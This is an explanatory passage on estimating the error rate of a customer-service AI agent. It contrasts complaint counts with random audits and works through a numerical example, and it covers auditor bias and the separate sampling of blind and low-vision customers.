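People learn from errors they notice, but a customer who never discovers a misread dose can't learn from it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured how much participants would bid to use an AI tool after it had made mistakes. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

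### Counting the errors nobody reports

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations. In 1,000 of them the customer asks for a person, and 100 customers complain. Staff investigate the complaints and confirm an error in 75.

The 10% escalation rate shows how many customers wanted a person. The confirmed complaints are better evidence, because each one is a known error, but they only show that the error rate is at least 0.75%. To estimate the rest, staff audit 400 conversations drawn at random from the 9,900 without a complaint, and find errors in nine:

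estimated errors = 75 + 9,900 × 9/400 ≈ 298

The estimated error rate is therefore about 3%, four times the rate estimated from complaints alone. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.9% and 4.9%.

Complaints are biased towards errors that customers notice and dislike. A blind customer, for example, may not know that the agent misread a label. Customers also complain about correct refusals, so staff have to investigate a complaint before counting it as an error.

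A random audit avoids these biases, but reading the agent's reply first can bias the auditor, much as a wrong suggestion did the radiologists. Answering the customer's question from the photo, records and rules before seeing the reply would be safer. Auditors also can't check a photo that the shop has deleted, or see a crack on a side that the customer didn't photograph. For some of these cases, they would have to call the customer.

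A random sample can also contain too few of the customers most at risk. If 2% of conversations involve blind or low-vision customers, an audit of 400 conversations will include about eight such conversations. As with calibration, this group needs its own sample, especially since complaints are least likely to reveal errors in these conversations.
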